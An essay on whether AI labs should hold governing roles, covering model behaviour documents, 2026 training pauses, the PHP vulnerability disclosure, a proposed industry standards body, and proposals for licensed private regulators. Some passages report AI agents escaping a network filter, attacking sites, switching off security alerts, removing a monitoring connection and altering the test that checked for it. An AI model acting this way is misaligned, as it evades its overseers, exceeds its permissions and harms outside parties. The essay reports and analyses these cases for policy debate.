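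A lab also decides what its model will do for everyone else, and writes many of these decisions into a model behaviour document. Anthropic's constitution for Claude tells the model to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choose the response that would be best across the whole group. A legislator reasons in much the same way. The constitution even covers questions about maximum doses of medicine, where Claude may give more latitude if it has good evidence that the person is a doctor, but should remember that people can pretend to be one.

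OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in May 2024, does the same job for ChatGPT. The two companies write, change and enforce their documents somewhat differently.

| | Constitution for Claude | Model Spec |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Form | Mostly values and reasons for the model to weigh, with a few absolute prohibitions | Mostly ranked rules with worked examples |
| Who writes it | Anthropic staff, with comments from outside experts and from Claude models | OpenAI staff, with feedback from the public |
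| Who else can adjust the model's behaviour | Business customers and users, within limits that Anthropic sets | Developers and users, except where a rule outranks them |
| How it changes | Anthropic issues a new version when it sees fit | OpenAI issues dated versions with a record of changes |
| How the company enforces it | Training and testing, with a separate usage policy for people | The same |
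| What a user can do about a refusal | Send feedback to Anthropic | Send feedback to OpenAI |

Outsiders can check compliance with the Model Spec more easily than with Anthropic's constitution, because they can often compare an answer with a specific rule. Anthropic leaves more to the model's judgement, which should help a nurse in a situation no rule covers but makes it harder for her to show that Claude has departed from the text. Anthropic also says that some models it trains for specialised purposes don't fully fit the constitution, so the published rules may not cover every customer.

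These texts differ from law mainly in how they take effect. A citizen can read a statute, break it and argue about it in court afterwards. A lab trains its rule into the model, so the user normally sees only a refusal or a slightly different answer, and may not notice that a rule was involved. Training is imperfect, and both companies acknowledge that their models sometimes depart from the documents. When that happens, only the company that wrote the rule can interpret it and correct the model. Both companies let suspended users ask for a review, but the reviewers work for the company.

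### How fast to go

In the summer of 2026 the labs also began to make decisions about speed that their critics had wanted governments to make. After the attack on Hugging Face, AI safety experts argued that the models involved might already have reached the level at which OpenAI's policy required a temporary halt in development, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026). OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused for two weeks some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success. It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. If the experts were right, OpenAI paused later than its policy required.

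Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood, investigated the attack and published their findings on 26 August. Their reports gave the public an account that OpenAI hadn't written alone. OpenAI started the large run two days later, and neither organisation could have made the company wait longer.

On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed a slowdown of its own. It had halted outside cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning. A month earlier, it had admitted that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests.

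OpenAI's broadest pause came in September. On the 20th, an agent in training got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any work in which they used tools. It would resume when it was confident it had additional safeguards. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to the agent's escape, while the Associated Press linked it to summer incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. Days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits it was given in internal tests.

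Any careful manufacturer might stop a production line after an accident. The labs deserve credit for these decisions, especially as OpenAI's rivals could keep working. But only OpenAI can judge whether it is "confident", and the limits of the pause were also hard to see from outside. Huxiu's *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026) describes an incident report in which OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6.1 Sol had switched off automatic security alerts on 3 October while repairing an internal process. Three days later, GPT-6 Astra removed a monitoring connection from a program and altered the test that checked for it. So both models were using tools inside OpenAI within two weeks of the announcement. Either the pause had ended by then or it did not cover these models, and the phrase "most capable models" allows both readings.

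Huxiu, relaying The Information, also reports that Altman told staff that OpenAI could not give up its competitive position while it waited for companies or governments to coordinate. Anthropic has given itself until 15 January 2027 to propose a policy framework for the pace of AI research or explain why it won't. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in November California unveiled plans that include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside labs. Those plans were still proposals, so each lab still decided for itself whether to resume training.

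### Who learns about a flaw, and when

In October 2026 a lab helped manage an emergency on the public internet. PHP, a programming language, reportedly runs 70% of websites. Its engineers had known of a weakness in it since an audit in 2024, but they knew of no way for an attacker to use it to take control of a machine. Every fix risked breaking other software, so the work kept stalling, as Greig (2026) explains in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*.

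OpenAI runs a scheme called Patch the Planet to repair free software that others depend on. Under this scheme, a security firm called Calif began examining the programming language PHP with OpenAI's models on 30 July 2026, at the request of the PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the language. Within two weeks, Calif found a flaw that could let an attacker run programs on a server without a password, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026). Wiz, a security company that Google owns, found the problems independently.

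OpenAI then led two months of confidential preparation. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, PHP's own maintainers wrote the fixes and controlled their release, while companies such as Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, prepared defences. Government cybersecurity agencies also took part. OpenAI therefore had much less control over this work than over Astra.

The fix was due out on 22 October. On 20 October, the flaws' reference numbers began to spread online, and Calif accidentally posted a video of the attack. The PHP Foundation moved the release up to 21 October. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) reports that Chainguard, a software supplier that had received the fix in confidence, published it more than six hours before the new time. The foundation objected that attackers could now study the fix before most people could install it. According to Tom's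 Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*, Chainguard's co-founder answered that he had consulted other researchers and had released the fix to everyone, not only his customers.

Governments and companies took hundreds of websites offline, including 32 British government services. According to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, Cloudflare saw tens of thousands of attempted attacks in the first 45 minutes and millions later, but the PHP Foundation knew of no successful attack by 24 October. On that evidence, the preparation probably prevented much harm.

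The advance notice didn't protect everybody equally. Cloudflare's customers, including those on free plans, had some protection about nine hours before the announcement. A town council that ran its own server with an old version of PHP had none, and the official fix did not cover versions 8.1 and older. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) puts the share of installations on unsupported versions at 73%. The council had no way to contest the announcement date or the list of those told first. A public hearing would have revealed the vulnerability, but an outside body could review such a list afterwards.

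According to *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026), OpenAI has since turned its experience into a five-stage plan, under which a program's maintainers decide who learns of a bug first. This limits the lab's discretion. But the PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, and maintainers with so few people will find it hard to reject the advice of a company that supplies the model, the researchers and much of the coordination.

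Labs also helped to make the flaw dangerous. A Wiz researcher told WIRED that no attacker could have used it before, "at least, not a human one". OpenAI was protecting the public from an ability that models like its own had created. OpenAI could reply that Wiz found the problems too, so criminals with a good model might have done the same. In *Black October*, Sundararajan makes the narrower argument that OpenAI's announcement spread the news far beyond security specialists while volunteers were still rushing to repair older versions.

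Labs also influence which software gets security help. In the first week of Patch the Planet, engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits found hundreds of bugs in 19 projects, according to the firm's *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), but many other projects were not included. After the PHP episode, Altman said he no longer thought "we will be able to fix all the bugs", as quoted in UNN's *Cybersecurity experts sound the alarm over a new era of AI-powered hacking* (2026). Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the file-transfer tool curl, is less worried. He argues in The Indian Express' *AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say* that the flaws AI finds tend to be exotic and hard to exploit. If Altman is closer to right, someone has to choose which systems to repair first, and at present a lab makes part of that choice when it decides where to send its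 engineers and its best model.

### A standards body of the labs' own

In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum to promote safety research and good practice, as Google announced in *Frontier Model Forum*. In July 2026 Hassabis proposed a stronger body, an American organisation funded mostly by the industry that would test the most powerful systems before release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*.

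Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays a later report by The Information, based on unnamed sources, that the three companies planned to create a standards body without federal oversight. They had first wanted that oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The body would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, but nobody had set out how it would enforce them. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

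Huxiu reports that in mid-October the founders still disagreed over whether the body should test models itself or leave testing to independent evaluators. No launch is publicly known as of early December. The labs are therefore preparing to set standards together through this body but have not yet begun.

The comparison with FINRA is less reassuring because the labs' body, as reported, would have no public agency above it. Stockbrokers who deal with the American public generally have to join FINRA, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, approves most of its rules, and a broker whom FINRA punishes can appeal to the commission and then to a court. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules but questions who gets to write them. His company competes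 with the three labs, so he has an interest in the answer, but customers could indeed insist that a small developer have a certificate designed by its largest rivals.

Some public bodies seem content to let industry lead. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI offers its expertise to an industry-wide effort and says it isn't seeking to impose requirements. On 4 December the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, published the Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of King Charles's September meeting with AI leaders. The principles call for prudence at the frontier and human accountability. According to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), they are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system.

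### Where a product decision becomes a public one

Every company decides what to sell, to whom and when, and most of these decisions need no public justification, even when they affect a great many people. A soft-drink company can change a recipe for a billion people without governing anyone. Scale matters more when the product affects what people can find out or do, because the company then uses one rule to settle a question that different schools, doctors and publishers would have answered differently.

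It also matters whether people can go elsewhere. By this test, setting rules in model behaviour documents is often close to ordinary business, because the nurse whose request is refused can still use her textbook or a rival chatbot. The hospital's engineer has fewer alternatives, because few models can do what Astra does and Anthropic had also restricted Claude Mythos Preview. A joint standards body might make AI safer, but if it succeeded, she would have even less choice because competing labs would follow the same rules.

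These cases differ from ordinary business most clearly in their effects on people who aren't customers. Someone applying for a benefit on a British government website in October may never have used ChatGPT. She had no contract with OpenAI to cancel, and probably didn't know that the company had spent two months preparing for the day the site went offline. A lab's decision to pause or resume training likewise affects anyone its agents might attack.

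Other industries put outsiders at risk too. A chemical plant can poison people who buy nothing from it, but in most countries it needs a permit, inspectors can enter it and its neighbours can sue. Labs are subject to general laws on hacking and negligence, but few governments require anything like a permit or inspection for a frontier model. Australia began to plan such requirements after an OpenAI agent got into a government health website that included a portal for Medicare statistics. The government called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. On 10 November it announced that it would make frontier AI companies accept independent evaluation and report incidents rapidly, with a regulator to enforce these duties, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). The government did not say when the law would take effect.

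## What is the case for giving labs a governing role?

Labs took on these public jobs largely by default, which doesn't show that they should keep them. There are serious arguments for giving a lab some part in governing AI, though each supports a smaller role than it first seems to. A lab understands the systems, its rules apply across borders, it can act as a check on the state, and it has to make some decisions because nobody else is in a position to.

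### Competence

Jade Leung, who helped to found the research centre GovAI and later worked at OpenAI, argued in a 2018 talk that private labs should lead in the early stages of governing AI. Leung's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Whoever governs a fast-moving and uncertain technology must understand it in detail and adapt quickly.
2. Labs can do this better than states, because they employ the experts and see new results first.
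3. Labs also have a commercial reason to govern well, since bad behaviour costs them customers and staff and invites expensive regulation.
4. Labs should therefore take the lead, at least at the beginning.

She said that a state that doesn't understand a technology tends either to clamp down on it out of fear or to act too late. As a precedent, she cited the companies that make DNA to order, which voluntarily began screening customers for malicious intent. A couple of years later, the American government made screening its policy. She didn't think companies were kind or could do everything. They can't pass laws, for example, and she thought outside groups were often needed to monitor compliance.

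But technical knowledge doesn't settle how much risk to accept or who should bear it. For example, a lab's engineers have no special expertise in deciding whether faster medical research is worth a greater risk of cyberattacks, because that is a question about values. Hadfield and Clark (2023) point out in *Regulatory Markets* that modern societies make such trade-offs through law and politics, which are ultimately accountable to citizens.

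When an audience member told Leung that labs are not democratic, she replied that people might accept less democracy in exchange for faster action and better-designed rules. She also admitted she hadn't worked out what recourse people would have if the labs went wrong. The trade is easier to accept as a temporary arrangement, while a government builds its own expertise, than as a permanent one.

Her claim that governments lack expertise has held up the least well, and her own career is evidence against it. She became chief technology officer of AISI, the British institute that tested OpenAI's Astra, and in August 2025 the prime minister also appointed her as his AI adviser, according to Tech.eu's *Former OpenAI policy adviser appointed UK Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025). Even Ball (2025), who argues against a central state regulator in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier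 Artificial Intelligence*, grants that the British and American institutes have by most accounts hired able people. The Astra tests suggest that AISI has the knowledge it needs but lacks power.

Her claim that states are slow is partly right. Ball notes that many legal thresholds were written before "reasoning" models appeared and would have missed those models, even though they were plainly at the frontier. China is the main counterexample. Its rules on generative AI took effect within nine months of ChatGPT's launch, and by 2024 a national standards committee had turned them into numerical tests. A model must refuse at least 95% of the questions in a forbidden set and no more than 5% of those in a permitted set. Hadfield and Clark caution that the effect on the quality and cost of AI systems is unknown. Chinese law also requires companies to maintain an internal Communist Party apparatus.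 This helps the state act quickly, but few democracies would want to copy it.

Labs see new abilities first, as Leung said, but they don't always foresee how those abilities will be used. Ball wrote on OpenAI's blog that in the attack on Hugging Face, agents built on one another's discoveries in ways their operators did not anticipate.

The evidence for her claim about incentives is mixed. Labs have been fairly good at writing the first version of a rule, but much less reliable at keeping it once it became burdensome. Their safety frameworks influenced later laws, much as DNA screening had influenced policy. But Google later dropped its list of forbidden applications, and Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

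### Reach

The argument from reach does not depend on labs being wiser than governments:

1. The dangers of frontier AI cross borders.
2. No state can make law for the whole world, and states are unlikely to agree on common rules soon.
3. A lab's rule for its model applies wherever people use that model.
4. Labs can therefore supply common rules that states cannot.

There is good evidence for the second premise. Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, explain that a country may delay or abandon regulation for fear of losing ground to others. Their later article gives the example of medical devices. Governments began to harmonise their rules for devices in 1992 and still had no common system twenty years later, even though devices are much less contentious than AI. In 2025, Ball saw no current path to a global authority for advanced AI.

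A lab's rule applies in many countries, but only to that lab's products. If OpenAI's model refuses to help with a cyberattack, the attacker can try a lab with laxer rules, or download an open-weight model and retrain it. A state's law applies mostly within its borders, but it can bind every supplier there, including foreign companies that want to sell in that market, as the EU's AI Act does.

Leung's best reply is that a handful of labs matter most, so it is easier to persuade their founders than the world's governments. An agreement among those labs could cover most frontier models in most countries, as long as the group stays small and its members keep to the agreement. This is a good reason to want labs to share minimum rules on dangers that nearly every country recognises, such as biological weapons, but not to let them settle questions on which countries reasonably differ, such as how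 a model should discuss religion or sex. On those questions, a single worldwide rule would override local choices that harm no one abroad.

### Balance

Ball's worry about a government that no longer needs soldiers, officials or taxpayers leads to a third argument:

1. A state that alone controlled the most capable AI could rule without much cooperation from its people.
2. Written limits will not restrain such a state unless somebody else has the power to resist it.
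3. Private labs have some of that power, because the state needs what they build.
4. Labs should therefore remain independent enough to resist.

Ball takes his model from the American Founders, who described political power with images from Newton's physics. In a solar system, moons orbit planets and planets orbit a sun, so power is spread unevenly among many bodies, and each body's pull affects the others. The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* (2026), a podcast interview, presents him as opposed to concentrating decisions about frontier AI in a small circle of government officials.

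A lab strong enough to resist a state may also be strong enough to dominate people who have no vote in it. It may not resist at all, since labs sell their models to governments, and a ministry and its main AI supplier will often want the same thing. A citizen then faces both of them together. Ball accepts much of this, since he also opposes control by one company or an oligopoly and wants the law to favour individuals and small organisations where it can.

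He would reply that nobody needs to trust any single lab if several labs compete and the courts and the legislature can still bind them all. This is a reasonable defence of private ownership, but it weakens the case for a governing role. To check a government, a lab needs the freedom to refuse it and courts that protect it for refusing, as an American judge protected Anthropic from the Pentagon's retaliation. It doesn't need authority over the public, because it can restrain a government by declining a surveillance contract, just as a newspaper can restrain one without governing anyone.

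### Necessity

Ball states the fourth argument in Hyperdimensional's *That Untravell'd World* (2026), a post in his own newsletter. He writes that "almost by necessity" the labs will shape some of the most important decisions in governing frontier AI, and may make some of them outright. He therefore expects a lab's internal governance to matter more than most people realise. Spelled out, the reasoning is:

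1. Some decisions arise while a lab is still building or testing a model.
2. Outsiders usually cannot learn of the problem and respond in time.
3. The lab will therefore make these decisions whether or not anyone wants it to.
4. It is better to make sure that labs do this well than to pretend that they won't do it.

When an agent in training got past a network filter in September 2026, someone at OpenAI had to decide whether to stop the run, and had to do so before any regulator could have heard about the incident.

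Ball wrote this shortly before he started at OpenAI, where his job would include the company's internal governance, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). He therefore had a professional interest in internal governance being seen as important, although he presents that belief as a reason for taking the job.

One can object that much of this necessity results from choices. Outsiders learn of problems late because few laws put them inside the lab. The American nuclear regulator stations its own inspectors at power plants, and OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to admit outside evaluators. A company that keeps outsiders out can't then justify making decisions alone on the grounds that no one else was there.

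Even at a plant with a resident inspector, however, it is the operators who shut down the reactor. A law can specify in advance when they must do so, and officials can review the decision afterwards, but someone at the controls has to recognise the moment. This narrower version of the argument is hard to deny, and it is the most convincing of the four because it doesn't depend on labs being wise or well-meaning. It gives labs mostly a duty to prepare, and no right to decide matters that can wait, such as who may use a finished model or what answers that model will give a billion people.

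### Ball's proposal for licensed private overseers

If labs will inevitably make some decisions themselves, somebody should check how they make them. In a 2025 paper, written when he was a think-tank researcher, Ball proposes giving this job to private bodies that act under public authority. His framework is more modest than the arguments above because the labs themselves would not govern.

Ball has several reasons for not giving the job to a single government regulator. The labs might capture it, but so might doctors, lawyers, teachers and other groups whose work AI threatens. These groups could press a central agency to require, for instance, that a licensed professional review whatever the AI produces. Ball also doubts that Congress would pay for a good regulator. The agency that enforces US chip export controls has bipartisan support but still uses outdated computer systems. He thinks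 competing private bodies would find money more easily and would be quicker to use AI in their own inspections.

The framework relies on *tort* law, under which someone who suffers an injury or loss can sue the person who wrongfully caused it. It has seven parts:

1. A legislature sets up a commission to license private overseers. Applicants must show technical and legal credibility and independence from the industry.
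2. A developer may opt in by seeking certification from one of these overseers, which publishes standards for safety and security and audits the developer once a year.
3. A certified developer gets a "safe harbour", meaning that people harmed by a user's misuse of its models cannot sue it in tort.
4. The commission periodically audits each overseer and decides whether to renew its licence.
5. The safe harbour does not protect a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
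6. An overseer can withdraw the protection from a developer that breaks its standards.
7. The commission can revoke the licence of an overseer that has been negligent, for example by ignoring a developer's violations.

The commission would include the heads of relevant government agencies and members appointed by Congress and the president. Ball wants its powers to be strong but narrow. It could investigate overseers and close them down, but it would have no general power to write rules for AI.

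In return for the safe harbour, the developer must meet a heightened standard of care. A standard of care is the degree of caution the law expects. In an ordinary lawsuit, a judge or jury decides afterwards what it required, but under Ball's scheme an overseer would set a more demanding standard beforehand. He leaves its content to the overseers, but the safeguards he has in mind include checking training data for security vulnerabilities, making models harder to trick into breaking their rules, monitoring use for illicit requests, and letting the government test models for national security risks before release.

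If a criminal used a certified model to defraud 10,000 people in a day, the victims could sue the criminal but, under the safe harbour, not the developer, unless the developer had been at least grossly negligent. The safe harbour wouldn't apply if the developer's own agents escaped from a test and defrauded the same people, because it covers only misuse by others. It therefore wouldn't have protected OpenAI from a lawsuit over the attack on Hugging Face.

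Ball defends the safe harbour by comparing AI with other technologies on which almost everything else depends. The victims of a telephone fraud, for example, can't sue the telephone company. He also fears that lawyers would pursue the richest company involved rather than the most culpable one, and that juries with no knowledge of AI would write its first safety standards. The comparison is fair for many uses of AI, but AI can also help to write the fraudster's script, which a telephone line can't. The safe harbour would also leave victims to bear some of their losses, since a criminal can seldom repay 10,000 people. Ball suggests softer versions that would reduce those losses. One would limit the safe harbour to incidents below a certain size, such as $500 million in property damage. Another would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, but let victims try to prove otherwise.

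Because the scheme is voluntary, the overseers would also miss any developer that chose to stay out. Ball sees that choice as a useful test of whether his system works better than ordinary liability. But lawsuits worry rich companies most, so a reckless developer with few assets would have little reason to join. That may be tolerable when the risk is fraud, but much less so when a model could help someone start a pandemic, since a single developer outside the system might be enough to make that possible.

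### Regulatory markets

Ball took much of his inspiration from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who was at OpenAI when the first version of their proposal appeared. Clark has an obvious interest in how governments regulate labs, but the proposal is stricter than Ball's. Governments find it hard to turn laws into technical requirements for AI, and industry bodies that can do so are not accountable to voters. Hadfield and Clark want to solve both problems with a regulatory market, in which the government decides what regulation must achieve and licensed private regulators compete to find the best way to achieve it.

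Their most detailed example concerns biological weapons. The government would set a date by which every developer of a frontier model must hire a licensed company to test whether people could misuse the model to make such weapons. A group of public experts would license a testing company only if its methods justified high confidence that the model would resist the best available attempts to misuse it. The experts would re-examine the companies as methods improved, and might replace their general judgement with specific measures over time.

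| | Ball | Hadfield and Clark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Must a developer take part? | No; it can remain under ordinary tort law | Yes; it must hire a licensed regulator |
| Who decides what counts as safe enough? | Mostly the overseers, though lawmakers could add targets later | The government, through measurable outcomes or general principles |
| Who works out the methods? | The overseers | The private regulators |
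| Why would a developer comply? | To keep its protection from lawsuits | The law requires it, and the regulator can impose fines if the government authorises them |
| What happens if an overseer fails? | It loses its licence, and its clients lose their protection | The government can suspend, restrict or revoke its licence |

Hadfield and Clark's proposal would leave the public with more control than Ball's, because officials would decide what regulation must achieve and no developer could avoid it. Ball's would require less of a legislature, which may make it easier to pass, and state laws on AI auditors and verifiers are already a step in a similar direction. Under both proposals a public agency would oversee the private bodies, while no such agency would oversee the standards body the labs are planning.

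Regulatory markets also address the problem of reach better than a lab's worldwide rule does. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven private regulators that check facial recognition systems for bias. Some examine the training data, others run statistical tests on the results, and one uses jury-like panels. Each country licenses the regulators whose methods it trusts and sets its own targets. A company could then sell in several countries by dealing with only one or two regulators, and no country would have to adopt another's idea of fairness.

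### What stops overseers from competing to be lenient

In both schemes the developer chooses its overseer and, at least in a regulatory market, pays for its services. An overseer could therefore attract clients by being easy to satisfy.

Ball's main safeguard is that when an overseer loses its licence, all its clients lose their protection from lawsuits. Suppose companies A and B both choose the most lenient overseer, and B's poorly supervised model causes a major harm. The commission can revoke the overseer's licence, which leaves A unprotected too. A careful company therefore has a reason to avoid an overseer with careless clients. Ball also suggests that overseers' staff might have to sell their investments in AI companies, and that the law could limit how many staff come from the industry.

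He calls revocation a blunt instrument, and it might be too blunt to use. If most of the leading labs had chosen the same overseer, both the overseer and the labs would know that the commission could punish it only by exposing almost the whole industry to lawsuits at once.

Hadfield and Clark want regulators to compete on cost and efficiency but not on how well they protect the public. Each regulator would keep its licence only if it achieved the outcomes the government set, and its rivals would have a commercial reason to report it for cheating. Officials might need to watch only five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies, and they could limit each regulator's market share so that none became too important to close.

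All of this depends on officials who are willing and able to act, as Hadfield and Clark acknowledge. They cite the failure of credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when the agencies had no formal government oversight and were shielded from liability for their errors. They also cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which followed repeated warnings from government inspectors that the aviation regulator's oversight was inadequate. A government that won't pay for a competent regulator may not pay for competent supervision of private regulators either.

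Frontier AI is an especially difficult case for a regulatory market. Hadfield and Clark warn that competition among regulators will be hard to sustain if only two or three companies build a particular kind of AI, and few more than that are at the frontier. Results are also harder to measure than in most industries. A government can count self-driving car accidents and soon notice if one regulator's clients crash more often. But it would have to judge a regulator's work on engineered pandemics before one happened, by looking at the regulator's tests and procedures, and a lenient regulator might look adequate until the first disaster.

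## What is the case against giving labs a governing role?

Garrison Lovely, a journalist who writes about the industry, asks who gave the labs permission to start building frontier AI. Defenders of a governing role mostly assume the labs will keep building it and focus on who should supervise the work.

### Consent

In November 2026 Amodei insisted that he wanted legitimate democratic processes to govern AI. Lovely (2026) replied in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that Amodei's goal of replacing people with machines is incompatible with a truly democratic approach. Lovely argues that a democratic process would begin by deciding whether to build such a technology at all. In Lovely's view, Amodei has already made that decision for everybody, though no one voted for it or would if given the chance, and the public can at most suggest adjustments.

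Lovely also argues that the oversight Amodei favors might come too late to affect how anyone builds powerful AI. When a CBS reporter asked Amodei in September whether he would hand the technology to the government, he said a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company. He preferred some kind of joint oversight by several elected governments, which he said would be "the work of years". But he has also written that powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2027.

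Lovely's evidence that Amodei wants to replace people is a sentence in which Amodei calls AI "a general labor substitute for humans". The sentence describes what the technology can do, and the essay it comes from also warns about job losses. OpenAI's Charter would have supported Lovely's argument better, because it defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

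The argument seems to prove too much, because it would also apply to the power loom and the tractor, neither of which was put to a public vote. If an invention that replaces labour needs public approval in advance, farm workers could have voted to stop the tractor, and their grandchildren would probably be poorer. Lovely could answer that displaced farm workers found jobs in factories and offices, whereas a machine that can do every job would leave people no other work to move to. This would be an important difference, but so far it is a prediction, and as Ball points out, unemployment is lower than many people who made that prediction would have expected.

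The objection is stronger when it is about danger. Most people accept that nobody may impose a serious risk on others without their agreement. Even this principle needs limits, since every driver puts pedestrians at some risk and can't ask each of them first. Societies deal with this through driving tests, speed limits and compulsory insurance, all of which a legislature can change. For larger risks, such as a nuclear power station or a new drug, they usually require official approval beforehand. By their own account, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic are building something at least as dangerous as a nuclear power station. This narrower version of the argument requires only that someone who answers to the public should have to approve the risk. It doesn't require a referendum on every invention or assume that the public would say no.

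It is hard to tell what voters would say about giving labs a governing role. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that two-thirds of voters in an exit poll at the American midterm elections in November thought AI would do society more harm than good. More than a billion people use ChatGPT every week, but people can use a product and still want the state to restrain its maker. President Trump's rejection of a slowdown gives the labs a kind of authorisation from an elected government, though not from the people outside the United States who bear the same risks.

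Anthropic's main reply is its founding argument that it is better for careful developers to build powerful AI first. This doesn't establish consent, because someone who gambles with other people's lives doesn't get their consent by showing that a rival would have been more reckless.

### Power that people cannot contest

People might object to labs governing them even if the labs wrote excellent rules and always meant well. In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that you are unfree whenever somebody else can interfere in your choices as they please, whether or not they ever do, a condition he calls *domination*. The slave of a kind master may go for years without a harsh word, but he still depends on the master's mood and has good reason to flatter him. Pettit thinks a law can restrict people without dominating them, provided that they share control over the lawmakers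 and can challenge the law effectively. For him, freedom requires institutions that force the powerful to take account of everyone's interests.

On this view, the lab that refuses to give out fatal doses can't justify its position just by showing that the rule saves lives, because it could widen the rule at any time to cover every question about medicines, and the nurse would have nobody to appeal to.

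But Pettit doesn't treat every refusal as interference. A shopkeeper who declines to stock a book isn't dominating the customer who wanted it. Pettit does count it as interference when a pharmacist will sell an urgently needed medicine only at an extortionate price, because the pharmacist is exploiting the patient's need. If a model refuses to answer the nurse, she is closer to the book buyer when she has a textbook on the shelf, and closer to the patient when her hospital has built all its reference software on that model and a child has just swallowed a bottle of tablets. Pettit would also object if the model gave her a deliberately vague answer and passed it off as its best, because deceiving people about their options interferes with them. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude not to give such answers.

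Elizabeth Anderson's *Private Government* (2017) argues that government exists wherever some people can give others orders and punish disobedience. She calls it private when those who take the orders have no standing to demand reasons or a say. Her main example is the American workplace, where an employer can dismiss most staff for almost any reason, including what they say outside work. She compares the defense that workers can always quit to saying that Mussolini was no dictator because Italians could emigrate.

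Her theory fits the refusal rule badly, since the lab isn't ordering the nurse to do anything. It comes closer if the nurse needs her user account to do her job and the lab can suspend it because she asked the wrong question. The theory fits the lab's own employees much better, including an engineer who thinks the rule is killing people and wants to say so publicly.

In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety and on making models follow human intentions. Two of them had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report, the three say that OpenAI punished them for being outspoken or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI says they broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that it agrees with their recommendations on safety. Outsiders can't tell who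 is right, and Anderson would object that OpenAI made the accusation, judged it and imposed the penalty. The dispute also matters to the public, because much of what people know about the labs comes from their staff. Sharma and Monalisa argue that people should not have to rely on employees speaking out to learn that something has gone wrong.

Seth Lazar's 2023 lecture *Governing the Algorithmic City* applies political philosophy to "algorithmic intermediaries", such as search engines and social media feeds, which stand between people and shape how they deal with one another. He argues that the companies that run these systems govern their users, even though they never issue a command. Elsewhere he proposes that anyone who exercises such power must be able to justify what they use it for, how they use it, and why they are the ones who hold it.

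The refusal rule has a good purpose, which is to prevent suicides. Its procedure is weaker, because the nurse gets no hearing. The lab's only claim to hold the power is that it built the model. Lazar's scheme shows why the two sides in arguments about refusals so often fail to answer each other. The lab defends the purpose of a rule, while its critics deny that the lab was entitled to make it.

The labs have two good replies. Competition reduces domination by giving users a way out, and somebody has to decide what a model will say, because even a model that answers everything reflects a decision. Pettit could accept both. He doesn't expect everyone to take part in every decision, and thinks people are protected if they can contest decisions before an independent body that can overturn them. The lab could keep writing its own rules if the nurse, or a nurses' association, could challenge a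 bad one before such a body. He would add that a state can dominate people as thoroughly as a company can, so having a ministry write the rules would help only if citizens could challenge the ministry.

### Advice from an interested party

Labs also advise governments on how to regulate them. Some people in the AI safety movement think governments should treat that advice as ordinary corporate lobbying, however sincere the people who give it. They argue that only investors and cloud companies can pay for the computing power a frontier lab needs, and that these backers will fund only a lab that is plainly pursuing profit. A lab that put safety ahead of profit would lose that funding and fall behind, so the labs that stay at the frontier behave like profit-seeking companies, whatever their founders intended.

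One argument against giving labs a governing role is that their company structures and voluntary safety policies will last only until they become expensive. Even honest policy staff can learn which proposals their employer will tolerate and stop making the others. Regulators may be slow to notice because many of these staff came from the same charities and research centres that advise governments independently. The argument does not apply to technical safety research, which labs have commercial reasons to want because customers prefer reliable products.

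Events, including the loss of Anthropic's pledge to pause, have supported much of this argument, but it is too strong as a general rule. OpenAI held back training runs and shelved a release in 2026 while its rivals kept working, and Anthropic has asked for a law that would let the government block the company's products. Someone could explain these decisions as protecting the brand or avoiding lawsuits, but a theory that can explain both caution and recklessness as profit-seeking doesn't predict much.

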